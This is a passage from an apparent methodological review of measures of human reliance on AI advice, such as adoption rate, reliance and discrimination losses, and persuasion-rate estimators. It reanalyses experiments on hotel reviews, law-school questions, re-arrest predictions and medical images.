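Schoeffer and colleagues warn that a new feature can make decisions more accurate just by making people follow more advice. If an AI is right 75% of the time, and people follow both its right and its wrong answers 10 percentage points more often, they gain 7.5 points of accuracy from the right answers and lose 2.5 from the wrong ones. Accuracy rises by 5 points, although they are no better at spotting errors.

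This is almost exactly what happened in the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. 240 people judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from an AI that was right on 75% of the cars. One group saw only the AI's overall answer. A second also saw its separate answers based on the photographs alone and on the technical details alone. A third saw the overall answer with an explanation, and a fourth saw everything. Participants saw the advice from the start and gave a single answer, so there is no unaided judgement from which to calculate γ.

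The researchers measured appropriate reliance as the correctness of the final decision, which makes it another name for accuracy. It rose from 61.8% in the first group to 66.9% in the fourth. But a breakdown of the decisions shows where the improvement came from:

| | Overall answer only | All answers and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was right | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Overrode the AI when it was wrong | 43.8% | 35.4% |
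| "Appropriate reliance" (accuracy) | 61.8% | 66.9% |

People in the fourth group followed more right advice and caught fewer errors. Their overall adherence was 9.2 points higher, at 74.1% compared with 64.9%. If that increase had been the same for right and wrong advice, it would have raised accuracy by 4.6 points, nearly all of the 5.1-point gain. The researchers also concluded from their own breakdown that the extra information made the advice more persuasive but did not make its errors easier to detect.

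Following more advice still left these people better off, because accepting all of it would have given them a score of 75%, well above what even the fourth group achieved. But someone who saw only the accuracy scores might conclude that the display had improved people's judgement and use it with a less accurate AI, where the same increase in adherence could do harm. The hotel-review experiment did not have this problem, because its AI was right exactly half the time, so extra adherence alone could not raise accuracy.

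### Influence when the answers already match

The dominance view, which Federico Cabitza and colleagues introduced in 2023, covers every way an AI system might change a decision. Its vocabulary can be confusing. According to Raees and Papangelis, a person who switches from a wrong answer to the AI's right one shows "beneficial over-reliance".

In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues developed the view into a set of measures and applied them to four medical studies with more than 300 clinicians and about 15,000 decisions. Their simplest measures divide by all recommendations instead of by disagreements. Dominance strength is the share of all cases in which the person changes their answer. Deference strength is the share in which they change it to the AI's, and it equals γ multiplied by the share of disagreements. In the example, both are 15/100, or 0.15. A low deference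 strength can therefore mean that people reject the AI's answers or that they seldom disagree with it.

Two of the four studies show how much the agreement fraction can hide: the knee study and one in which seven orthopaedists looked for spinal fractures in 12 X-rays.

| | X-ray study | Knee study |
|---|---|---|
| Final decisions that match the AI's answer | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Dominance strength | 0.24 | 0.06 |
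| Deference strength | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| Influence index | 0.27 | 0.00 |

The influence index is the increase in agreement with the AI from first to final answers, adjusted for chance agreement. Final decisions in the two studies matched the AI's answers almost equally often, but the AI influenced the orthopaedists substantially and the radiologists hardly at all.

These figures also make it possible to estimate γ. The orthopaedists changed their answer in 24% of cases and switched to the AI's answer in 19%. With only two possible answers, they must have abandoned an answer that the AI shared in the other 5%. Their first answers therefore matched the AI's in about 58% of cases (72 − 19 + 5) and differed in 42%, so their γ was about 0.19/0.42, or 0.45. The same calculation gives about 0.1 for the radiologists, so the two groups also differ in γ.

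However, unlike dominance strength, γ leaves out the 5% of cases in which orthopaedists abandoned an answer that the AI had just supported. The model in *Beyond AI advice* assumes that people never abandon an answer the AI supports, as does the example with the scans. The X-ray study is tiny, but its result suggests that researchers should check this assumption before relying on it.

Campagner and colleagues go further and count changes of confidence. Their measure of appropriate reliance is the share of all cases in which one of the following happens:

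- the person adopts right advice after a wrong first answer
- the person keeps a right answer against wrong advice
- the person and the AI are both right, and the person becomes more confident
- the person and the AI are both wrong, and the person becomes less confident or corrects the error

This captures something that γ cannot, since an AI that makes doctors surer of their shared mistakes does harm even if it changes no answers. But the confidence ratings can outweigh everything else. In the example, the first two items contribute 18 scans (11 + 7), while the 70 matching scans could contribute anything from 0 to 70, so the same decisions could score anywhere from 0.18 to 0.88. The measure also counts a case as a failure when the radiologist is right and already completely confident, because their confidence cannot increase.

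Campagner and colleagues also compare this score with what chance would produce, and found it below chance in three of the four studies. This may be partly because their model of chance assumes that confidence is equally likely to rise or fall, and excludes the common case in which it stays the same. A clinician who sees a matching answer and keeps the same confidence rating will therefore tend to score worse than chance.

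### The objection that γ ignores rejected advice

Campagner and colleagues argue that Guo and colleagues' definition measures only half of appropriate reliance, because it covers adopting right advice but not rejecting wrong advice. Campagner and colleagues write the definition as the number of correct switches divided by the total number of cases.

Guo and colleagues' Definition 1 uses a different formula, which divides the number of times the person adopts the AI's differing answer, right or wrong, by the number of disagreements. The person rejects the AI's answer in the remaining disagreements, so a γ of 0.5 also means that they rejected half of its differing answers. The appropriate level of reliance also reflects both adoptions and rejections, because the ideal decision-maker earns payoff by rejecting advice that is probably wrong. The criticism is fair only if a researcher reports γ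 alone, because γ doesn't show whether the person was right to reject those answers.

Campagner and colleagues also object to measures that use only some of the cases, such as the switch fraction and relative self-reliance, because smaller samples make estimates less certain. They prefer ratios that use the whole sample. Their measure of automation bias, for example, compares the odds that a person gives up a right answer for wrong advice with the odds that they keep it:

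Automation bias = [4 / (100 − 4)] / [7 / (100 − 7)] ≈ 0.55

A value well above 1 would mean that the person usually follows wrong advice. If the person and the AI agreed on 900 more scans, the ratio would become 0.57, but the larger sample would add little information because we would still have only 11 cases that show how the person responds to wrong advice.

### Questions with more than two answers

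When there are four possible diagnoses, a radiologist and the AI can disagree and both be wrong. Guo and colleagues' definition includes these cases because the two answers differ. Schemmer and colleagues' measures exclude them because each measure requires either the radiologist's first answer or the AI's advice to be right.

Suppose a person disagrees with an AI system on 100 such scans:

| Who was right | Scans | AI answers adopted |
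|---|---|---|
| The AI | 50 | 30 |
| The person | 20 | 6 |
| Neither | 30 | 24 |

Relative AI reliance is 30/50, or 0.6. If the person keeps their own answer on the other 14 scans in the second row, relative self-reliance is 14/20, or 0.7. These figures suggest that the person is fairly careful about advice. But γ is 60/100, which includes the 24 scans on which the person replaced one wrong diagnosis with another. The person accepted the AI's answer far more readily when they had no good answer of their own, and Schemmer and colleagues' two measures do not show this.

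If every wrong answer counts the same, the 24 changes made no difference to the person's score. But if mistaking one cancer for another is less harmful than calling a cancer benign, some of the changes may have helped a patient and others may have hurt one.

For the link between γ and the two rates to hold here, the false alarm rate must cover all wrong advice that differs from the person's answer. In this example it is 30 out of 50, or 0.6, rather than 1 minus relative self-reliance, which would be 0.3. The hit rate is also 0.6, so the person cannot tell right advice from wrong.

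### Choosing a measure

The measures disagree less than their names suggest, because most of them describe different things. Researchers can choose among them by deciding what they want to know:

| Question | Measure | Value for the 100 scans |
|---|---|---|
| How often does the person adopt the AI's answer in a disagreement? | γ | 0.50 |
| Is that too often or not often enough, given what they could see? | γ compared with γ^r | 0.50 and 0.67 |
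| How often does right advice correct a mistake? | Relative AI reliance | 0.58 |
| How often does a right answer survive wrong advice? | Relative self-reliance | 0.64 |
| How well does the person tell right advice from wrong? | d′ | 0.55 |
| Does the person tend to accept advice or reject it? | c | 0.07 |
| How much of the whole caseload does the advice change? | Dominance strength | 0.15 |
| How good are the resulting decisions? | Final accuracy | 0.78 |

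For a two-answer task, readers can calculate nearly all of these measures if researchers publish how many cases fall into each combination of first answer, advice and final decision. The example needs only six counts: 60, 10, 11, 8, 4 and 7. The exception is γ^r, which also requires a record of what the person could see in each case and how often each party was right in cases that looked the same.

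## How are the rate and its benchmarks estimated from data?

Filling in those six counts requires the unaided judgements, which most workplaces never record. Experimenters can ask for them just before showing the advice or in an earlier session, or estimate them from other people who work without the AI. Each method can distort γ differently.

### Recording a first answer

Most experimenters ask people for their own answer before showing them the advice. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used this sequential protocol, in which people may then revise their answer. Four used a concurrent protocol, which collects no initial answer, so at least two experiments used both.

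Schoeffer and colleagues note that people asked to answer before seeing the AI's recommendation may cling to their first answer. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, compared the two protocols in a study of 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet-care company Mars. The radiologists examined X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings, with help from an AI system the company was considering. One group saw the AI's output alongside each X-ray. The other group entered provisional diagnoses before seeing the output. This second group agreed with the AI less often, whether or not the AI was right, and rarely revised a diagnosis when the AI disagreed with it.

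This result may have arisen because radiologists who answered first stuck to their answers, or because those who saw the AI's output first anchored on it without forming a view of their own. If the first group stuck to their answers, a sequential experiment underestimates γ for a clinic that shows the advice from the start. If the second group anchored, some people in that clinic have no unaided judgement, and an assumption behind the definition fails. Comparing how often the two groups agreed with the AI does not show which explanation is right.

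Earlier experiments with laypeople gave mixed results. Fogliato and colleagues cite one in which people who answered before seeing the advice relied less on wrong advice, and another in which the order made no detectable difference. *Decoding AI's Nudge* (2024) cites evidence that delaying the advice may reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance, in the conventional senses of those terms. The sequential protocol is therefore an intervention as well as a measurement, and its estimate of γ applies to people who have to answer before seeing the advice.

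A recorded first answer also does not always reflect a judgement. In the Mars experiment, only about 7% of the findings were present, and the software set every finding to "no" until the radiologist changed it. A radiologist who never considered a finding therefore left the same record as one who looked for it and ruled it out.

### Judging the same cases weeks apart

Separate sessions make it harder for people to stick to their first answer. *Beyond AI advice* reuses data from a study in which 21 endoscopists diagnosed 504 bowel lesions from video clips and then, at least two weeks later, diagnosed the same lesions with an AI's advice. After that many clips, they probably remembered few of their original answers.

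But a person's answer from two weeks ago may differ from the one they would give today. Suppose that the person in the example changes their unaided answer on 10% of scans when they look again. In the second session, they would disagree with the AI on 30 scans, and they adopt its answer on 15 of them. The old record correctly lists 27 of those 30 as disagreements, and the person adopts the AI's answer on about 13.5 of the 27. The record also wrongly lists as disagreements 7 of the 70 scans on which the person now agrees with the AI. Those 7 look like adoptions, so the estimate is (13.5 + 7)/34, or 0.60 instead of 0.50.

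The same thing happens when researchers predict the unaided judgement with a statistical model, as in *Decoding AI's Nudge*. If the model wrongly predicts disagreement in a case where the person already agreed with the AI, researchers count an adoption that didn't happen.

Researchers can check how consistent people are by showing them some cases twice without advice. In a skin-cancer study that *Beyond AI advice* also reuses, each of 116 doctors diagnosed 15 images, one of which was a repeat. One repeat per doctor is enough to roughly estimate the doctors' average consistency, but it gives almost no information about any one doctor's consistency.

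### Using a control group

In a concurrent experiment, researchers can compare the people who see the advice with a control group that judges the same cases alone. Julian Berger and colleagues do this in *Beyond AI advice* for the datasets that lack first answers. For each case, they find the share of the control group that disagrees with the AI, which is the most that the advice could change. They then divide the change that actually occurred by this share:

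estimated γ = (m₁ − m₀) / (1 − m₀)

Here m₀ is the share of people who give the AI's answer without advice, and m₁ is the share who give it with advice. In the example, m₀ is 0.70 and m₁ is 0.85, so the estimate is 0.15/0.30, or 0.5.

Economists use the same ratio to study persuasion. In *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, Jun and Lee (2018) define the persuasion rate as the share of people who take an action after receiving a message, among those who would not have taken it without the message. When they apply it to the effect of watching Fox News on voting Republican, they leave out people who would have voted Republican anyway, to avoid counting "preaching to the converted". If the message is an AI's recommendation and the action is giving the AI's answer, the persuasion rate is γ.

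Jun and Lee prove that the ratio equals the persuasion rate if the message deters nobody from taking the action. The rise from m₀ to m₁ is the number of people who adopt the AI's answer minus the number who abandon that answer after seeing that the AI agrees with them. If nobody abandons it, the rise is just the number who adopt it.

If some people do abandon it, the ratio is too low. *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences* (2024) shows that it is then a lower limit on the true rate, provided that the message's overall effect is not negative. *Persuasion Effects in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2025) explains why researchers cannot do better without further assumptions: they never see the same person both with and without the message. The two shares alone give these limits:

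max{0, (m₁ − m₀) / (1 − m₀)} ≤ γ ≤ min{1, m₁ / (1 − m₀)}

In the example, γ could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1. It would be 1 if people adopted the AI's answer on all 30 disputed scans and abandoned an answer they shared with the AI on 15 others.

The difference can be large. For the orthopaedists in the spinal X-ray study, the ratio is 0.14/0.42, or 0.33, while their γ is about 0.45.

Comparing groups with and without AI advice can also reveal an influence that γ misses, because γ counts a choice close to the recommended one as a rejection. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), participants picked a treatment from a grid that combined amounts of fluid with amounts of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. When the AI's advice was poor, 38.8% of decisions made with the advice were one step away from a plan it mentioned,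 compared with 25.5% of those made without it, although the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09).

### Cases on which the control group is unanimous

When everyone in the control group agrees with the AI, the formula divides by zero, and Berger and colleagues enter a zero instead. Suppose the whole control group agrees with the AI on four of ten cases. On the other six, people adopt the AI's answer in half of their disagreements, so γ is 0.5. Including the four zeros lowers the average to 0.3, because people who had no advice to reject are counted as having rejected it.

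A small control group will sometimes be unanimous by chance. In the hotel-review dataset, five people judged each review without help. If 30% of all people would disagree with the AI about a review, all five will still agree with it 17% of the time (0.7⁵).

Berger and colleagues also enter zero when people with advice match the AI less often than the control group does, which pushes the estimate up. If the advice has no effect on a case, the advised group will still match the AI sometimes more often and sometimes less often than the control group by chance. Replacing the negative differences with zeros makes the average positive, which looks like a small amount of reliance. There is no reason to expect the two rules to cancel out.

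Adding up the changes over all cases, then dividing by the sum of the control group's disagreements over all cases, would help with both problems. Unanimous cases would add nothing to the denominator, and chance differences in opposite directions would offset each other. Each case would also count in proportion to how often people disagree with the AI about it, as it does in Definition 1.

No calculation of this kind gives the γ of an individual. Pairing each advised person's decision with the answer of a random member of the control group gives badly wrong estimates. Suppose that on every case 70% of people give the AI's answer unaided, and that the advised group ignores the advice completely. The random partner disagrees with the AI in 30% of pairs, and in those pairs the advised person still gives the AI's answer 70% of the time. The estimate of γ is then 0.7, but the true value is 0.

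This is a risk for the framework's own applications. Two of the three experiments that Guo and colleagues reanalyse, on hotel reviews and on law-school admission questions, used separate groups. For these, they describe the human recommendation as a draw from the distribution of people's answers to the same question. Such a draw is enough to calculate R_0 and R, which do not involve the final decision, but not enough to calculate γ, or R^m, which depends on γ.

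### Override rates from systems in use

An organisation that has used an AI tool for years may know how often its staff override the tool, but have no first answers and no control group. Imagine two workplaces that each handle 1,000 cases:

| | Claims office | Clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Cases on which staff alone would have disagreed with the AI | 100 | 500 |
| AI answers that staff adopted in those cases | 0 | 400 |
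| Overrides | 100 | 100 |
| Override rate | 10% | 10% |
| γ | 0 | 0.8 |

The claims staff never defer to the AI, but they seldom disagree with it. The clinic's staff disagree half the time and give way in four disagreements out of five. If staff always keep an answer that the AI shares, then

Override rate = Pr(disagree) × (1 − γ)

The override rate alone cannot determine γ, because the probability of disagreement is also unknown. An auditor who took the 10% override rate as evidence of heavy reliance would be right about the clinic but completely wrong about the claims office.

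Old accuracy records narrow the range of possible values for γ but don't determine it. Suppose a hospital has the figures from the example: its radiologists were right on 71% of scans before the AI arrived, the AI is right on 79%, and the radiologists now override it on 15%. If each scan has two possible answers, these accuracy rates allow the radiologists to disagree with the AI on anywhere from 8% to 50% of scans. They must disagree on at least the 15% that they override, so γ could be anything from 0 to 0.7.

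The hospital could get a better estimate by running the AI on old scans that radiologists had already read without it. This would measure the rate of disagreement directly, as long as neither the patients nor the radiologists had changed much since. If they had, the hospital could compare its change over time with that of a similar hospital without the AI. *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences* adapts the persuasion rate to such comparisons. It also defines a "backward" rate, the share of matching answers that the message caused. In the example this is 15/85, or about 0.18, so more than four-fifths of the decisions that match the AI's answer would have matched it anyway.

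When a tool shows doctors an alert only for patients whose risk score is above a cut-off, patients just below the cut-off can serve as the control group because they are much like those just above it. If doctors treat 40% of patients just below the cut-off and 55% of those just above it, the ratio is (0.55 − 0.40)/(1 − 0.40), or 0.25. *Persuasion Effects in Regression Discontinuity Designs* develops this approach for persuasive messages. The result applies only to patients near the cut-off, who are likely to be the ones doctors are least sure about.

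The most reliable method is to withhold the advice on a small random sample of cases. This creates a proper control group, but some patients would go without advice that might have helped them.

### Calculating the benchmarks

Guo and colleagues explain their calculations with an imaginary experiment. Two hundred people each predict whether 20 defendants will be rearrested, first without help and then with an AI's recommendation. This gives 4,000 observations, each with a defendant's profile, both recommendations, the final decision and the correct answer. The calculation has five steps:

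1. For the baseline R_0, score all the unaided judgements, score all the AI recommendations, and take the higher average.
2. For the benchmark R, group the observations that have the same signal. In each group, find out which recommender scored better and follow it throughout. Then average over all observations.
3. For the observed payoff B, average the scores of the final decisions.
4. For the mis-reliant benchmark R^m, take each participant's γ. Then assign the same share of adoptions to the disagreements in which the AI has the greatest expected advantage.
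5. Subtract to get the two losses, and divide each by Δ.

Step 4 uses each participant's own γ because opposite errors can cancel in an average. Suppose half the participants each adopt 15 of the 30 disputed AI answers and the other half each adopt 25. The group's average γ is 0.67, the appropriate level. But R^m is 80 for one half and 81 for the other, so the average reliance loss is (83 − 80.5)/4, or 0.63.

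However, individual rates are noisy. If people disagree with the AI on 30% of cases, someone who completes 20 trials has only six disagreements, and a single decision changes their γ by 0.17. Some of the measured reliance loss will then be due to chance.

Guo and colleagues use the bootstrap to show how precise the results are. They repeatedly draw a random sample from the 4,000 observations and redo the whole calculation on it. The spread of the results gives an interval for each quantity. Their pseudocode samples individual observations, which treats 20 decisions by one person as if they came from 20 different people. Since some people accept much more advice than others, the intervals will probably be too narrow. Sampling participants and keeping each person's decisions together would avoid this.

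### When almost every case is unique

Step 2 works only if signals repeat. No two hotel reviews have the same text, so each group would contain a single review with a single correct answer. Guo and colleagues therefore approximate R from above and from below.

The upper bound is calculated by treating every case as its own signal, so the ideal decision-maker knows in hindsight which recommendation was right. Statisticians call this overfitting because the rule fits the data perfectly but would not work on new cases. In the example, the ideal decision-maker gets all 30 disputed scans right, so R is 90. With only 15 adoptions, the ideal decision-maker follows the AI on 15 of the 19 scans where it is right and keeps the person's answer on the other 15 disputed scans, 11 of which the person got right. R^m is therefore 60 + 15 + 11, or 86.

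| | Clear and blurred scans | Every scan unique |
|---|---|---|
| R | 83 | 90 |
| R^m at 15 adoptions | 80 | 86 |
| Δ | 4 | 11 |
| Reliance loss | 3 scans (0.75) | 4 scans (0.36) |
| Discrimination loss | 2 scans (0.50) | 8 scans (0.73) |

Which loss is larger depends on the method. The upper bound widens the gap between the person and the ideal by seven scans that nobody could have got right from the information available, and six of those count as discrimination loss. A manager who saw only the right-hand column would try to teach the person to spot the AI's mistakes, when the larger problem is that the person adopts too few of its answers.

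Recruiting more participants doesn't help, because the correct answer to a given case is the same for all of them. A bootstrap interval doesn't reveal the problem either, because it measures the effect of chance but not of hindsight. For 100 scans, a 95% interval around the upper bound would run from about 84 to 95, which excludes the true value of 83.

The upper bound also brings back two problems that the definition was meant to solve. It makes the assessment of reliance depend on outcomes, since its ideal decision-maker accepts advice only when the advice turns out to be right. It also exaggerates the loss when the AI and the person are almost equally accurate. In the earlier example, where the AI is right in 51% of disagreements, someone who never follows it gets 2 fewer correct answers per 100 disagreements than someone who always does, but the upper bound puts their reliance loss at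 51 answers.

For the lower bound, Guo and colleagues sort the signals into groups of similar cases, for example with the k-means algorithm, and let the ideal decision-maker see only which group a case belongs to. Ignoring the differences within a group cannot raise the expected payoff, so the estimate should not exceed R as long as the groups are large enough to give reliable averages. They choose the number of groups by forming the groups on one part of the data and testing them on the rest. More groups raise the estimated payoff but widen the gap between the payoffs on the two parts, which is a sign of overfitting.

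R depends heavily on how the disputed scans are grouped. If they all form one group, the best rule is to follow the AI every time. R is then 79, the same as the baseline, and the losses are undefined because Δ is zero. Splitting the scans into clear and blurred raises R to 83, and treating each of the thirty scans as its own group raises it to 90. If the researchers had recorded each patient's age but not whether the scan was blurred, grouping by age might have left R at 79.

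A negative discrimination loss can reveal that the groups are too coarse. With a single group, an ideal decision-maker who must adopt 15 AI answers has to choose them at random and scores only 75. The real person scored 78 with the same number of adoptions, so their discrimination loss would be negative, and they must have used information that the grouping left out.

Guo and colleagues base their main results on the upper bound and report that grouped signals support the same conclusions. However, for the experiment on reoffending, they identify different conditions in the main text and the appendix as having the lower reliance loss. Researchers who use the method should report both losses calculated each way. A range for R alone is not enough, because each loss is a difference divided by another difference, and all three quantities in it can change.

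### A problem in the published pseudocode

The paper's pseudocode for R^m (Algorithm 6) does not quite match the definition. The definition holds fixed the share of AI answers adopted in disagreements. The pseudocode instead ranks all of a participant's trials by the AI's expected advantage, including those on which the person and the AI gave the same answer. It then counts the differing AI answers the participant adopted and assigns that many adoptions from the top of the list.

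When the two answers match, the AI's advantage is zero, so these trials rank below the disagreements in which the AI is the better choice and above those in which the person is. If a reader adopts 25 of the 30 disputed AI answers, the pseudocode assigns 20 adoptions to the clear disputed scans and the other 5 to scans on which the reader and the AI agreed, where adopting the AI's answer changes nothing. R^m stays at 83, and the reliance loss is 0. If the list contains only disagreements, the other 5 adoptions fall on blurred scans, R^m drops to 81, and the reliance loss is 0.5.

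The error affects only over-reliance. A reader who adopts 15 AI answers gets the same R^m either way, because all 15 adoptions are on clear scans. For a reader who always follows the AI, reliance loss falls from 1 to 0 and discrimination loss rises from 0 to 1.

Guo and colleagues' written description of the same step has a different problem, because it accepts AI answers up to a fraction γ of all 20 signals instead of the disagreements alone. Applied literally to the example, it would give a reader with a γ of 0.5 50 adoptions instead of 15. Twenty would be on the clear disputed scans and 30 on scans with matching answers, so under-reliance would also disappear from the results.

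This error could affect the experiment with law-school admission questions. Guo and colleagues found that participants relied on the AI too much but lost very little payoff by doing so, and the printed algorithm would tend to produce that pattern. Their released code may rank only the disagreements, in which case the error is only in the paper and their results stand. Anyone who programs the method from the paper should remove the agreements before ranking.

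## What have experiments analysed in this way found?

Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments, in which people judged hotel reviews, answered law-school admission questions and predicted re-arrests. They chart the losses without printing the values, so most of the numbers have to come from the original studies.

### Fake hotel reviews

Lai and Tan used 1,600 reviews of Chicago hotels, half genuine and half invented by paid online workers. They trained a simple word-counting classifier on 80% of the reviews, and it classified 87% of the rest correctly. In each group, 80 workers then judged 20 of the remaining reviews each.

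| What the workers saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The review only | 51.1% |
| The AI's answer | 61.9% |
| The AI's answer and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
| The AI's answer and its most influential words highlighted | 72.5% |
| The AI's answer and a statement that it was 87% accurate | 74.6% |

Lai and Tan concluded that as the AI's influence grows, decisions improve but people lose some agency. They also concluded that highlighting words could help almost as much as stating the AI's accuracy, while putting less pressure on the person.

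Guo and colleagues compared these scores with the rational baseline, which here is the AI's own score of 87%. Every group scored well below it. The rational benchmark was only slightly above the baseline, so even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from the workers' judgements.

According to *Beyond AI advice*, which reuses these data, workers without help disagreed with the AI on 49% of reviews. The two accuracy rates imply that the AI was right on about 42 of every 49 disputed reviews and the worker on about 7. Someone who always chose the right side would therefore get only about 7 more reviews right per 100 than the AI, and would have to find those 7 among 49 disputes.

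Guo and colleagues conclude that the experiment was poorly suited to studying complementary performance. Bansal and colleagues had made a similar criticism. They found complementary performance in none of the eight earlier results they examined, including two on hotel reviews, and suggested that one reason might be that the AI far outperformed people. The rational benchmark adds a way to measure how much room for improvement an experiment leaves.

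The workers also adopted too few of the AI's answers. Their final answers matched the AI's on 78.7% of reviews when they saw its most influential words, and on 73.4% when the software highlighted words at random. If workers always kept answers that matched the AI's, γ was about 0.57 in the first case and 0.46 in the second. Both values are far too low, because the AI was right in 87% of disagreements. Workers who saw random highlights followed the AI significantly more often than workers who saw only its answer, even though the highlights carried no information.

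Guo and colleagues also compared the group that saw the influential words with the group that learned the AI's accuracy. The two groups had similar reliance losses, but the group that learned the accuracy had a lower discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues suggest that the accuracy figure helped workers tell which of the AI's answers to accept. It is hard to see how it could have done this directly, because the figure was the same for every review. It could have helped indirectly if workers who knew it overrode the AI only when they had a strong reason to.

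Lai and Tan's own breakdown gives mixed support. In all five groups that saw the AI's answer, workers followed it more often when it was right, but the difference was significant in only two. One of these groups learned the AI's accuracy, and the other saw random highlights, which cannot have helped anyone spot an error.

In a further test, Lai and Tan told some workers that the same AI was only 50% accurate. These workers still followed it more often than workers who received no accuracy figure. The effect disappeared when Lai and Tan added that the AI was correct 5 out of 10 times, so many workers had probably not understood what 50% meant.

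### Law-school admission questions

Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. In one task, workers answered 20 four-option questions from a preparation book for the American law-school admission test. In a pilot study, people were right on 67% of the questions, and the AI, a small language model called RoBERTa, was right on 65%.

About 100 workers in each group saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Some groups also saw a short argument for its first choice, for its top two choices, or for one or two choices depending on how confident the AI was. The researchers, not the AI, wrote these arguments, adapting some from the book and composing plausible ones for the wrong options.

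All the groups achieved complementary performance. Workers who saw only the AI's answer and confidence scored 20.1% higher, in relative terms, than workers without help. Adding arguments did not significantly improve performance further. An argument for the AI's first choice made workers more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, which Bansal and colleagues took as a sign of over-reliance in the conventional sense.

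Guo and colleagues agree that the teams beat both the person and the AI, and that the arguments made no significant difference. But the teams covered only a small part of the distance between the baseline and the benchmark. Workers in every group relied on the AI more than was appropriate, yet the reliance loss was very small. Most of the loss came from adopting the AI's answers on the wrong questions.

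Guo and colleagues therefore recommend that designers use explanations that help people see where the AI tends to be right and where it tends to fail. If over-reliance were the main problem, a designer might instead try to make people more sceptical of the AI in general.

Bansal and colleagues had tried a similar approach, with adaptive explanations that supported the AI's second choice as well as its first when the AI's confidence was low. People agreed with the AI less often on those questions, as intended, but their scores did not improve. One possible reason is that rejecting a doubtful answer helps only if the person can find a better one. Another is that the AI made some of its errors with high confidence, so the explanations did not flag them.

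Guo and colleagues' main analysis may also overestimate discrimination loss because it uses the hindsight benchmark. They found the same pattern when they grouped similar questions, but 20 questions provide little data for learning such groups.

The workers may not have been trying to maximise the payoff used in the analysis either. Guo and colleagues count one point for each right answer, but Bansal and colleagues paid $0.30 for each right answer plus bonuses for passing thresholds of 30%, 50% and 85%. A worker close to a threshold had a reason to care about passing it as well as about the number of right answers.

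### Re-arrest predictions

Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021), in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, asked 531 online workers to predict whether offenders from Pennsylvania would be re-arrested. Each worker judged 40 profiles. They learned the outcome for the first 14, and for the rest they saw a statistical model's prediction. One group saw the prediction with the profile, while the other answered first, then saw the prediction and could revise. Everyone gave both a probability and a yes-or-no answer.

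The original analysis found no clear difference between the groups in accuracy or in the kinds of error they made, but Guo and colleagues found that the workers who answered first had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss. Answering first seems to have brought their overall rate of adoption closer to the ideal without helping them choose which predictions to adopt.

The two analyses can differ because the baseline was slightly higher for the group that saw the prediction immediately, which made the same accuracy a weaker result for that group. The same model advised both groups, so the higher baseline may only mean that this group happened to receive easier profiles.

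This is the least secure of the three reanalyses. The group that saw the prediction immediately gave no first answers, so its reliance level has to come from other people's answers. Guo and colleagues' check with grouped signals also gave the opposite result for reliance loss.

Guo and colleagues also report that people did better at giving probabilities than at giving yes-or-no answers. They scored both with the same formula:

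S = 1 − (answer − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the person was re-arrested and 0 if not, so a yes-or-no answer scores 1 when it is right and 0 when it is wrong. Someone who reports 50% for every offender scores 0.75 each time without knowing anything about them. The statistical model was right on 67% of the profiles that *Beyond AI advice* reuses, so its yes-or-no answers would score 0.67 on average. The higher scores for probabilities may therefore come from the formula rather than from greater skill.

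Within each task, people's probabilities scored higher with the model's help than those of people alone, but their yes-or-no answers scored about the same. The advice may have moved many estimates in the right direction, but not far enough to change the answer.

### Ten datasets together

*Beyond AI advice* combines ten datasets containing 41,809 choices by 1,229 people. Doctors looked for skin cancer and classified growths in the bowel. Other participants judged online reviews, news headlines, possibly faked videos and the risk of re-arrest. The hotel reviews and the re-arrest predictions come from the studies above, and two sets of product reviews come from other parts of Bansal and colleagues' study.

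The AI was right in disagreements that made up 21% of all cases and wrong in disagreements that made up 13%. Since people adopted 34% of the right answers and rejected 80% of the wrong ones, every 1,000 cases divide like this:

| | Disagreements | AI answers adopted |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 210 | 71 |
| AI wrong | 130 | 26 |
| **Total** | **340** | **97** |

At this level of reliance (γ = 97/340, or 0.29), people correct 71 errors and make 26 new ones by following the advice, a net gain of 45 correct cases over deciding alone. Accepting every recommendation would correct 210 errors and cause 130, a net gain of 80.

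On average, people lost more accuracy by rejecting the AI's right answers than they gained by avoiding its wrong ones. But accepting every recommendation was not necessarily best in all ten tasks, since people alone were slightly more accurate than the AI on the book reviews.

### Letting a second person settle disagreements

Berger and colleagues propose a rule under which one person and the AI answer without seeing each other's answers. If the answers match, that answer is final. If they differ, a second person decides the case, also without seeing the AI's answer, so no one has to judge the AI's advice.

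Berger and colleagues tested this rule by pairing the recorded answers of people who had worked without AI. The rule scored higher than people with AI advice in all ten datasets, although the gain on beer reviews was negligible. It does require a second person's time.

| Dataset | Cases that need a second person | Gain over a person with AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | 49% | 6.7 points |
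| Re-arrest | 38% | 5.8 |
| Skin cancer (20 dermatologists) | 35% | 4.7 |
| Faked videos | 42% | 4.6 |
| Skin cancer (109 clinicians) | 33% | 3.3 |
| News headlines | 48% | 3.0 |
| Bowel growths, experts | 20% | 2.2 |
| Book reviews | 22% | 2.2 |
| Bowel growths, non-experts | 25% | 1.1 |
| Beer reviews | 30% | 0.3 |

The main result is a gain of 4.45 percentage points, but it depends heavily on the re-arrest study, which supplies more than half of the cases. With each dataset weighted equally, the average gain is about 3.4 points.

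When the AI was right in a disagreement, the second person sided with it 71% of the time. People who saw the AI's advice adopted it about half as often. But the second person also sided with the AI in 53% of the disagreements in which it was wrong. The AI's answer therefore became the final answer in about 64% of all disagreements, compared with 29% when one person had the final say.

The rule does better mainly because it adopts the AI's recommendation more often. The second person was barely better than people with advice at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones (d′ of about 0.48 versus 0.43). At the rounded rates, the rule gets 210 of the 340 disagreements right, the same number as accepting every recommendation.

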